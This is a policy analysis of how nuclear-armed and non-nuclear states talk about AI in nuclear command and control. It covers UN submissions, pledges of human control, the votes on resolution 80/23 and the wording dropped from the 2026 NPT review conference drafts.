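American statements about AI's dangers are mostly indirect. In January 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended talks with Russia and with China about AI's impact on crisis stability. This implies an impact worth discussing, but the commission only advised the government and did not speak for it. In its defence law for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that humans carry out a president's nuclear orders, which suggests that legislators thought AI could do so. Both texts appear in the Arms Control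 Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Neither text explains how AI would cause harm, and neither does anything from the Trump administration that the factsheet includes.

### China

China told the UN that military AI is "reshaping future warfare paradigms" and poses potential challenges to peace. It said states should avoid "misunderstandings and miscalculations" and prevent an arms race. Its reply does not mention nuclear weapons and hardly explains how a miscalculation would happen. China was more reserved about benefits than the Western states, saying only that AI should help maintain peace and reduce collateral casualties.

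The Chinese statement came closest to addressing strategic stability in its demand that states not seek "absolute military superiority through AI" at the expense of others' legitimate security interests. China has long feared that American sensors and precision weapons could disarm it, so the demand seems to reflect concern about second-strike capability. This is an inference, since the wording is broad enough to cover drones or cyber operations as well.

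In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China says that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons systems, "to prevent unauthorized actions". That passage addresses the danger of a machine acting without permission. Britain and Pakistan wrote more about the danger that a leader might give permission because a machine has misled him.

### Russia

Russia's assessment is the most favourable to AI of the seven. It told the UN that AI-based weapons and equipment can perform assigned tasks more effectively than a human operator and make errors less likely. It attributed some of the harm that armed forces do by mistake to operators' mental or physical state and to their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Russia was writing there about strikes that hit civilians, not about nuclear warning.

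Russia did accept that the technology carries risks. It listed ways to reduce them, including realistic testing, fault tolerance, trained operators, protection against intrusion and an emergency stop. These measures address weapons that malfunction or fall under someone else's control. Russia's discussion of risk does not cover shorter decision times, automation bias or unintended escalation.

One item on Russia's list conflicts with what other governments say. To make military AI safer, Russia recommended giving priority to its use in gathering and processing information for military decisions. This is reasonable in that software that only provides information cannot fire a weapon. But Britain and Pakistan see this use as a source of danger in itself, because people may believe a wrong output and act on it. At least one nuclear-armed state therefore seems to differ from the others on the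 facts about decision support, as well as on what rules to adopt.

### Israel and North Korea

Israel did not discuss nuclear issues in its reply. It welcomed discussion of AI's benefits "as well as potential risks", without naming any risks, and said that AI might help forces comply with the laws of war. Israel has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly discuss how AI affects its control of them.

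North Korea is silent altogether, with no reply in the UN report. The Arms Control Association's factsheet has no entry for either country. Their silence is poor evidence of what they are building, but North Korea's is an especially important gap in the record because it is the state Horowitz most expects to be tempted by automation.

### Promises of human control

In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States prepared a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), for that year's NPT review conference. They undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the commitment covers at least some of the warning and advice that precede a decision, as well as the decision itself. The paper doesn't define which actions are "critical",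 so it is unclear how much of that warning and advice is covered.

The paper never mentions AI, although diplomats treat this as a commitment about AI. The three governments presented the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy". In a separate item, they promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. Decision time is now a recurring concern in the debate on AI, but the paper does not link it to any technology. The paper is strong evidence of what the three governments intend to do, but it offers almost none about what they think AI does.

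Washington repeated the promise that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, which called for a human "in the loop" and extended the promise to decisions to end nuclear use as well as begin it. In February 2023 it tried to spread the principle through its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that any state could endorse. The first version recommended that states keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that recommendation from the version it opened for endorsement that November. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes the declaration as containing the recommendation, but only the original version did. Removing it did not change American policy, but it meant that Israel, which endorsed the declaration later, made no nuclear promise by doing so.

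In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the sentence from the 2022 paper almost word for word. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear-armed states that endorsed the blueprint were the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

China agreed to a narrower statement. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the decision itself but not the steps that inform or execute it. The two also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. The affirmation is a political statement with no legal force or verification procedure, and Biden left office two months later. Neither side appears to have renounced it. The Trump administration restated the American policy in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference,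 and China has published its white paper, but the Arms Control Association's factsheet lists no later joint statement.

The table gives each government's most recent wording on nuclear weapons, taken from the UN replies and the factsheet. The Russian text is an unofficial translation.

| State | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" (2026) | Information, and carrying out the order |
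| France | Recalls the 2022 commitment (2026) | Actions "critical" to informing and executing |
| United Kingdom | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times" (2025) | Political authority; the 2022 commitment goes further |
| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | The decision |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" (2026) | The whole nuclear field, with no step specified |
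| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) | Decisions |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" (2025) | Decisions on use |
| Israel, North Korea | None | |

The number of states that have made such a statement has grown quickly. Participants at a workshop described in *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) counted four of the five nuclear-weapon states. The exception was presumably Russia, which mentioned human responsibility for the use of force in its reply to the UN that spring but made no specific promise when discussing control. By July 2026, the Arms Control Association counted all five, plus India and Pakistan.

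The wording has not converged in the same way. Russia told the UN that it is inappropriate to bring "meaningful human control", the term Pakistan uses, into the discussion because the term has no legal standing. Russia would also let each state choose its own forms of control, and would accept a design in which either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" can step in. It was referring to AI-based weapons in general. If it held the same view of nuclear forces, it might accept one machine supervising another, though the emphasis in its 2026 report on human judgement and on oversight by the country's highest leaders suggests otherwise.

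### Who accuses whom

In these documents, nuclear-armed states accuse rivals of undermining deterrence with AI, but never by name. China addressed its demand about military superiority to "all countries, especially the major Powers", and added that AI must not become a tool for "pursuing hegemony", its usual term for American dominance. Pakistan referred to a state considering a strike on second-strike forces, plainly meaning India. Britain wrote of "hostile actors" who attack AI systems and of a rush for strategic advantage that could lead countries to use AI in unacceptable ways.

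Each of these states describes the danger as coming mainly from others. France does so most clearly, attributing the benefits to its own systems and the threats to stability to AI in the wrong hands. A government can give this kind of warning while putting any amount of AI in its own forces, so the warning is little evidence of whether it thinks the technology itself is dangerous. The British and Pakistani remarks on automation bias and on software that nobody can explain are better evidence, because these faults would affect any user, including Britain and Pakistan.

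When these governments accuse each other by name, the accusations are not about AI. Russia objected to the "responsible use" summits that Western states organise, calling them divisive and closed to other views. In their 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States condemned Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine. The United States recently accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests. One explanation is that governments can see almost nothing of the AI in a rival's command system, so they have little to point to. Another is that all the major powers are pursuing the same uses, and an accuser would invite questions about its own.

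### Talks among the five

Since 2010, senior officials or technical experts from the five nuclear-weapon states have met irregularly to compare doctrines in a forum known as the P5 process. Presidents and prime ministers have never taken part in these meetings. The forum produced its best-known results just before relations collapsed. In December 2021 the five states submitted a joint paper on strategic risk reduction to the NPT conference, according to the Arms Control Association. On 3 January 2022 their leaders issued a statement, *Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races*, which has no passage on AI. The statement affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and called reducing strategic risks one of their foremost responsibilities.

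Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. By that summer the three Western members were writing their principles, including the commitment on human control, without Russia and China.

Interest in the forum revived in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February with no successor. According to an Agence France-Presse report on SpaceWar, a senior US official then said the "next logical, natural step" was to bring arms control to the five, though he left other formats open. China had refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia, saying its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A meeting of all five is easier for Beijing to accept, since Britain and France have fewer weapons than China.

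France, which held the chair, told the NPT conference through its foreign minister on 27 April that the five would be urged that year to discuss measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to producing fissile material for weapons, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and the start of talks on strategic stability. AI was not on the list, though it could come under strategic risks or strategic stability, and a French official might well say that it does.

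Officials from the five nuclear-weapon states met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, alongside the UN First Committee. Several diplomats anonymously confirmed the meeting to the magazine Arms Control Today, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). As of that November issue, none of the five governments had said publicly what they discussed or whether they agreed on anything, so it is impossible to tell whether AI came up.

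Events around the consultations suggest that other matters were more pressing. Washington had been talking quietly with Beijing about China's growing arsenal and an alleged Chinese nuclear test in June 2020. In May the three Western states had proposed that all five discuss ways to monitor nuclear tests. On 8 October, the same week as the consultations, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw repeated the allegation against China at a public event, along with older charges against Russia. Several diplomatic observers called his presentation "confrontational". The next day senior Chinese officials denied a CNN report that Beijing had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories.

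The Arms Control Association complained in its September editorial, before the October meeting, that the nuclear-weapon states had held no sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. That is still true unless they discussed it privately at the New York talks. In early December, all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the TPNW's first review conference. The treaty's members used the conference to warn them about the risks of AI in nuclear command and call on them to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

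## What have states without nuclear weapons said about AI's effects?

The TPNW parties, which issued that warning in December 2026, make up less than half of the world's non-nuclear states. About thirty others rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, and the rest belong to neither group. Governments in all three groups have raised the dangers of military AI, but they draw different conclusions. TPNW parties treat AI as one more reason to abolish nuclear weapons. States that rely on an ally's weapons want to make accidents less likely while keeping that protection. The rest are harder to summarise, and some worry as much about which countries will own the technology as about how it might start a war.

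### The Secretary-General's 2025 report

The widest sample of views from states without nuclear weapons is the UN report that also contains the replies of seven nuclear-armed states. The General Assembly requested it on 24 December 2024 in resolution 79/239, which the United Nations describes as its first on military AI. South Korea and the Netherlands, both umbrella states, proposed the resolution. The report was the first that a secretary-general had published on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook.

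The UN's disarmament office wrote to governments on 12 February 2025, and they had two months to reply in time for the printed report. Thirty-one states and the European Union replied in time. The table sorts the states by their relation to nuclear weapons.

| Group | States whose replies are in the report |
|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed (7) | China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United Kingdom |
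| TPNW parties (7) | Austria, Chile, El Salvador, Indonesia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru |
| Umbrella states (10) | Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Spain |
| Other non-nuclear states (7) | Argentina, Egypt, Iran, Serbia, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine |

The sample is lopsided. About a third of umbrella states replied, compared with about a tenth of TPNW parties, and Egypt was the only African government that replied. The views that the report attributes to "several States" therefore lean towards those of countries that practise nuclear deterrence or depend on it.

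The report does not count the replies that mention nuclear weapons. In the United Nations' 51-paragraph summary of what governments wrote, one paragraph deals with nuclear command. According to that paragraph, several states stressed human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems and were concerned that AI might be used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). States also noted "potential repercussions for strategic stability and escalation", but the paragraph does not specify the repercussions or name the states. The summary later records a suggestion that the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, discuss AI "in particular in relation to nuclear weapons".

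The summary is much more specific about military AI in general. Governments worried that AI would leave less time for decisions, that people would trust it too much, and that faster operations or technical failures would cause misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation. Several feared an arms race. Some thought AI might favour attack over defence, or lower the threshold for using force. These concerns make nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states sound alike, but the summary doesn't apply them to nuclear weapons. It also lists speed as a chief advantage of AI, including in decision-making, and several states thought better situational awareness could help calm a conflict.

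In his own conclusions, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that the risks of nuclear weapons will last as long as the weapons do, and urged the states that have them to agree meanwhile that any decision on nuclear use "be made by humans, not machines". This covers only the decision, not the warning and advice that come before it, so he asked for less than France, Britain and the United States had promised in 2022, but he asked it of all nine nuclear-armed states. He also recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, but the General Assembly settled for informal exchanges in 2026, as Bruun and colleagues report.

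### The TPNW parties

Mexico, Austria, Kazakhstan, El Salvador, Kiribati and Malta were among the sponsors of resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, which the UN General Assembly passed in December 2025 with 118 votes in favour, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. All six have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can absolutely guarantee that they won't be used.

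Almost everywhere, the treaty's members make the case for abolishing nuclear weapons before they discuss AI. At the First Committee in 2025, South Africa, speaking for the parties and signatories, called elimination "an imperative for global security and the survival of humanity". Guterres similarly said in his message to the treaty's review conference that nuclear weapons "do not make us safer" (allAfrica, 2026). The argument is that a nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in it and that no one could give the victims adequate help, so even a small chance of such a war is too much. The case for abolition gets stronger if AI raises that chance, but it still stands if careful use of AI lowers the chance, because the chance is not zero.

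The arithmetic of repeated risk is on their side up to a point. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of nuclear use is 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one use in fifty years is then

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39 per cent.

If human control and better procedures halve the yearly risk, the figure for fifty years drops to about 22 per cent. That is a large gain, and a government that cares about the next few decades should want it. But the total still reaches 39 per cent, after a hundred years instead of fifty. This calculation leaves out the risk in a world without nuclear weapons, where conventional wars between great powers might be more common and a state might secretly rearm. Supporters of deterrence think that risk is large, while TPNW parties think the present risk is worse.

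The TPNW parties also see a role for themselves in an issue that nuclear-armed states tend to regard as their own. *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes the political document from their March 2025 meeting, which refers to the majority of non-nuclear states "bridging divides, promoting diplomacy". Non-nuclear states have some claim to be heard on what might cause a mistaken launch if every country would suffer from one.

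Braulio Fausto, who works on disarmament at Mexico's UN mission, gave one of the fuller accounts of AI's possible effects on 29 November 2026, at a forum held by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that he expected fast processing to shorten the time for decisions and leave fewer chances to de-escalate, and feared that bias and false information would affect military responses. He also made the less familiar point that governments, which already have to work out what a rival intends, must with AI also keep track of how a complicated system is behaving, when its output depends on the data it gets and the setting it works in.

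Fausto granted that AI might improve security by sorting data quickly and identifying threats more accurately. A second secretary's remarks at a campaigners' forum carry less weight than a national statement, but they show that an official of a leading TPNW state can argue against nuclear weapons without denying AI's appeal.

### The review conference of December 2026

The treaty's first review conference opened in New York the next day and ended on 4 December. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, according to Arete News. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, quotes their warning that building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". The parties also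 called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.

The parties hold firm views on nuclear weapons, but the quoted sentence is cautiously worded. It uses "could" and doesn't commit them to any theory of how the harm would come about. Because it includes early warning, their concern covers software used to warn leaders of an attack as well as anything that might carry out an order. China and India, by contrast, have promised human control only over decisions.

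*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports that the declaration elsewhere refers more bluntly to "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and calls nuclear weapons a threat "to the security of every state". The declaration also calls an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine "imperative". A government that relies on deterrence could accept the sentence about AI but not the text around it.

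Only the treaty's 75 parties adopt the declaration. Another 26 states that have signed but not ratified the treaty took part, and 46 came as observers, bringing the total to 147, or "almost 150" in the AP's words. An observer's attendance doesn't show whether it agrees with the declaration. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, said the conference had influenced Britain and France anyway. Her examples, reported by the Daily Sitka Sentinel, were a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear-test veterans and a French law that widens compensation for test victims. Both concern past nuclear tests, so they aren't evidence that the parties can affect what Britain or France does with AI in nuclear command.

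These states opposed nuclear weapons long before anyone proposed machine learning for missile warning, and they would still oppose them if the software worked very well. Their warning is therefore weak evidence that AI in particular is dangerous, much as Pakistan's is when it describes threats from India. In demanding human control, however, the parties are asking nuclear-armed states to improve how they run a system that the parties want abolished, and some abolitionists might worry that this makes the system look respectable. A wish for abolition alone doesn't explain the demand, so the parties presumably think that machines could make things worse in the years before disarmament.

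### The umbrella states

Japan, South Korea, Australia and Germany rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, which makes it harder for them to raise concerns about AI in nuclear forces publicly. A false alarm in the American warning system would endanger them too. But their security depends on rivals believing that the American deterrent works, and publicly doubting the American command system would weaken that belief. Such states therefore have reason to discuss the risks of military AI in general terms and say little about American nuclear forces.

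States without nuclear weapons have hosted the summits on responsible military AI, which met in the Netherlands in 2023, South Korea in 2024 and Spain in 2026. All three hosts are under the American nuclear umbrella. The Seoul text reused the 2022 commitment on human control made by the United States, Britain and France, so South Korea didn't have to ask them for anything new. Germany's foreign ministry funded the SIPRI study by Su and colleagues, which finds that nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states share concerns about the reliability of AI and about unintended escalation. The finding suits the German government, which would like there to be a middle ground, but the funding is no reason to think the finding is wrong.

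Japan, Australia and Germany also belong to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve countries that submits joint proposals to NPT conferences. The other members are Canada, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The group's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (25 March 2026) lists eleven areas for reducing nuclear risk, including "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities" and preventing unintended or accidental use.

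The paper never names AI. That may mean little, because the group's members say they based most of it on their older working papers. But its wording suggests a different danger from the one in the TPNW declaration. "Vulnerabilities" most naturally refers to the risk that someone, such as a hacker, might use new technology against nuclear forces and their command systems. The TPNW parties worry about what happens when nuclear-armed states install the technology themselves. A US ally can raise the first problem without criticising anything the United States does.

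Several of the other proposals would help against AI's effects, whether or not they were written with AI in mind. The Initiative calls for nuclear-weapon states to take weapons off high alert, which would give a leader more time after an alarm no matter how fast the software is. It also calls for less entanglement between nuclear and conventional weapons, and for crisis-proof communication lines that a government could use to ask its rival about a suspicious signal before acting on it.

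The Initiative also shows that states in the first two groups can agree on some points. Seven of its members are umbrella states and four (Chile, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines) are TPNW parties. They agreed that no country could respond adequately to a nuclear explosion in a populated area, and that risk reduction is "in no way a substitute for nuclear disarmament". They also asked nuclear-weapon states to "strengthen crisis stability", although some non-nuclear states object to the idea of strategic stability itself. Mexico backed a paper on making nuclear weapons less dangerous and, eight months later, one that calls deterrence a fallacy. It sees risk reduction as a step towards disarmament, while Japan or Poland may consider the same measures worthwhile even if disarmament never happens.

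Japan did not attend the TPNW conference. Karim reports that Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor, criticised her native country's government at the ICAN forum for its absence and said it had a "special" responsibility to pass on survivors' experiences. Japan supports the humanitarian case against nuclear use in the Initiative's paper, which asks world leaders to meet survivors, but it avoids the TPNW conference, where others conclude that deterrence should end.

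### The Non-Aligned Movement and regional groups

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long demanded the total elimination of nuclear weapons, although three of its members, India, Pakistan and North Korea, have them. It sent no joint reply to the Secretary-General, but eight members replied separately: Chile, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran, Pakistan, Peru and Singapore. Two of the eight have nuclear weapons and three have joined the treaty that bans them, so it is hard to infer a common view of AI and deterrence from their replies.

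Concerns that developing countries often raise about technology stand out in the UN summary. Governments feared that AI would deepen technological inequality between states, and some thought that growing imbalances would themselves cause instability. On this view, it would be dangerous for only three or four countries to have advanced military AI, even if the software never failed. Governments also warned against discriminatory export controls and against rules that would hold back peaceful uses of AI in developing nations.

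Argentina, which belongs to neither the Movement nor the TPNW, told the United Nations that AI shortens the time for human decisions and lowers the threshold for the use of force. It also listed undetected bias and technological asymmetries as dangers. It asked for "verifiable safeguards" and significant human control, but opposed "general or premature regulations" that would limit a country's own development of defensive technology. Argentina names some of the same effects as Mexico, but its reply doesn't mention nuclear weapons or argue for disarmament or nuclear risk reduction.

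Regional groups have treated military AI mostly as a matter of defence cooperation. Southeast Asian defence ministers issued a joint statement on AI in the defence sector in 2025, and ministers from the Americas adopted a declaration at Mendoza in 2024. The European Union and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights are the only regional bodies with replies in the report. The EU would struggle to take a pointed position on deterrence because its members include France, most of NATO's European allies, and the TPNW parties Austria, Ireland and Malta. Guterres encouraged regions to develop transparency and confidence-building measures suited to their circumstances. In Latin America or Southeast Asia, such measures could make conventional forces more predictable, but they would not cover nuclear command because no country in either region has nuclear weapons.

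Non-nuclear states say much less about how their own AI might affect other countries' nuclear forces. Su and colleagues point out that AI in conventional weapons gives even technologically limited states new ways to disrupt an adversary's nuclear assets. The UN summary doesn't list this among governments' concerns, and the TPNW parties addressed their demand for human control to the nine nuclear-armed states. Yet among non-nuclear states, Ukraine has sent AI-guided drones against Russian early-warning radars, and Australia has helped test software for tracking Chinese submarines.

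## Why do states that see the same danger disagree over human control?

Governments with similar worries about AI tried twice in seven months to agree on a text about human control of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution in late 2025, but six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. At the NPT review conference in spring 2026, draft wording had unusually broad support but was dropped the day before the conference ended.

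### What resolution 80/23 describes and demands

A UN General Assembly resolution has a preamble that gives the reasons for it, followed by numbered operative paragraphs that state what the Assembly wants done. In resolution 80/23, the claims about AI are in the preamble and the duties are in the operative paragraphs, so a government could accept one and reject the other.

Two paragraphs of the preamble describe what AI might do. In the fifth, the UN General Assembly is concerned that AI-driven decision-making in NC3 could reduce human control and oversight. This could bring "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and leave less time to act and respond, especially when leaders are deciding whether to launch. The sixth lists malfunction, exploitation, intrusion and bias as limits of AI that could lead to misleading results and to hallucinations, which are false but plausible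 outputs. Both paragraphs end with the concern that someone could use a nuclear weapon accidentally, unintentionally or without authority. The Assembly describes these risks conditionally and doesn't accuse any state of having built such a system.

The preamble also notes two existing promises to maintain human control. The promise by China and the United States covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the wider one by France and Britain also covers informing and executing that decision. The United States had made the wider promise too, but the preamble leaves this out. Another paragraph recommends exploring how AI could help verify disarmament. The preamble mentions no benefit of AI for missile warning or for a leader's decisions.

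In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over NC3, including any part that uses AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. In the second, it "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies and doctrines that affirm this control, put it into practice, and declare that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States should report their steps to relevant forums, but only voluntarily and without harm to their national security. The Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in the third paragraph, and puts the subject on the agenda of its next session in the fourth.

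"Nuclear-weapon states" usually means the five that the NPT recognises, so the request to publish policies may not apply to Israel, Pakistan or North Korea. (India calls itself a nuclear-weapon state, though the treaty does not recognise it as one.) The demand for human control is not limited to particular states, so it covers all nine nuclear-armed states.

The resolution requires no inspections, creates no new body and imposes no costs. Mexico's delegate stressed the last two points when introducing the draft on 30 October 2025, according to the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript whose wording is approximate. Mexico had consulted other governments since July and told them, "This is your text."

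### How states voted

The First Committee adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Accounts differ on the date, but the UN's voting record gives 31 October 2025. On 1 December the full Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Central African Republic had not voted in the committee.

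The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. It kept the preamble's sixth paragraph, on AI's technical faults, by 94 votes to 8 with 47 abstentions, and approved the paragraph placing the subject on the next session's agenda by 101 to 7 with 43 abstentions.

| State | AI's technical faults | Next session's agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | No | No | No |
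| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| South Korea | No | Abstained | Abstained |
| Belgium, Canada, Japan | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pakistan's votes are the clearest case of a government accepting the description of the danger but not the policy. They match what Pakistan had told the Secretary-General that spring about faulty software and misplaced trust. South Korea did nearly the reverse, voting against the description of AI's faults but only abstaining on the text that contained the duties.

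All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained on the text as a whole, and so did Japan. Among the allies that openly rely on US nuclear weapons, only Australia voted in favour. Some states that abstained still wanted the subject discussed, since Belgium, Canada and Japan voted to bring it back the following year.

Part of the drop from 115 votes to 94 is due to absence, because only 149 states voted on the paragraph about AI's faults, compared with 167 on the whole text. States did not vote separately on the paragraph about shorter decision times or on the demand for human control, so the record doesn't show how many of the eight opponents would have accepted either one by itself.

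The paragraph on faults is also badly drafted, which gave governments a reason to hesitate other than denying the danger. It treats automation bias as something that affects "training data and algorithmic design", when it is a tendency of the people who use the software. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph. According to the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland explained on 3 November that it thought the wording mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

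### How they explained their votes

France spoke after the vote on behalf of Britain, the United States and itself. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) contains only one criticism of the draft, that it does "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their 2022 commitment to human control. They did not dispute that AI could distort a decision or shorten the time available to make it.

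The complaint about benefits has some merit, because the resolution's examples of useful AI all serve disarmament, while these three governments value AI mainly for awareness and early warning. But other states had the same complaint and voted differently. Japan said it abstained because the text had to balance risks and opportunities. Australia also said the text should have been more balanced, but voted for it, calling it an important signal about human control. The complaint is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason the three governments voted no.

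Russia gave a fuller argument before the vote, calling it counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from strategic stability as a whole. It said such discussions belong "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential" because they involve extremely sensitive matters. It also called the resolution premature, arguing that states have not agreed on what artificial intelligence is or what human control means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different readings. Russia urged other delegations to vote against the draft.

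India accepted that AI in NC3 "raises questions" and repeated that humans would take decisions on nuclear use. It abstained because the subject is complex, states lack a common understanding of the concepts, and AI might improve NC3. It also repeated its warning against stigmatising a whole technology. China, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Korea explained their votes on other drafts at the meetings of 30 October or 3 November, but not on this one, so their reasons can only be inferred.

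Some supporters thought the text too weak. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition on disarmament to seek wider agreement, only for nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back". Zimbabwe said that a vote for human control was not a licence to use nuclear weapons. Switzerland welcomed the resolution but said it neglected what is particular about human control in the nuclear field and was vague about follow-up.

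That follow-up was due in autumn 2026. The Assembly's 81st session opened in September with the subject on its provisional agenda, as the resolution had required. An agenda item lets states debate the subject or propose a new draft, but does not require them to propose one. It is not yet known whether the First Committee voted on a new draft that autumn.

### The NPT drafts of April and May 2026

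The NPT conference worked differently. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote the text himself after listening to the parties, and would have needed all of them to accept it. He produced a "zero draft" very early and then four revisions. Of the nuclear-armed states, only the five that the treaty recognises could object to the wording on AI.

| Draft | Wording on human control and new technology |
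|---|---|
| Zero draft | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures against risks from emerging technologies, including interference with command and control |
| Rev. 2 | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control"; measures to mitigate risks from AI |
| Rev. 3, 21 May | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev. 4, 22 May | The general phrase on emerging technologies; nothing on human control |

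Many states supported the zero draft's wording, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command and asked for an explicit duty on nuclear-weapon states to keep effective human control over decisions on nuclear use. By Rev. 1, delegates had other concerns. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* named Iran's nuclear activities as one of the few issues that might lead a state to block the final text.

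On the Monday of the last week, Viet opened Rev. 2 for comment paragraph by paragraph. Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *The Clock Ticks Down* that two full sessions ended before delegates had finished with the preamble. The next draft came out of private consultations and had 45 operative paragraphs instead of 93.

*One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an analysis written the day Rev. 3 appeared, found that Rev. 3 had replaced the language on human control with a single general phrase about emerging technologies, in a longer list of topics for discussion. Rev. 3 was also softer overall. Rev. 2 had urged nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war and had named some, such as keeping weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert. Rev. 3 only called on them to "explore voluntary measures".

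Russia appears to have been the main reason the wording was cut, though the evidence is second-hand. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea all endorsed some version of it. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it was dropped. InDepthNews (2026) goes further, saying that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts.

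Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. The evidence does not support so broad a conclusion, because they attribute Russia's objection to the other governments. Those governments may share Russia's doubts, but when any party can block a text, they do not need to say so once Russia has objected.

Russia objected even though its own paper for the conference contained a similar promise. *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter post by strategicsimplicity, quotes the paper as saying that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and that Russia continually ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment". By "unnecessary", Russia may have meant that it already does this and saw no need for a treaty conference to ask for it. A government can sincerely follow a policy and still not want to answer to others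 for it. The objection also fits Russia's older dislike of "human control" as an international term, since its paper uses "involvement" and "judgment" instead.

The last draft came out around midnight on the night of 21–22 May. According to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, it kept the general phrase on emerging technologies and added detail on crisis communications and contacts between armed forces. It contained nothing on human control, and it no longer included the zero draft's references to the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces and to interference with command and control.

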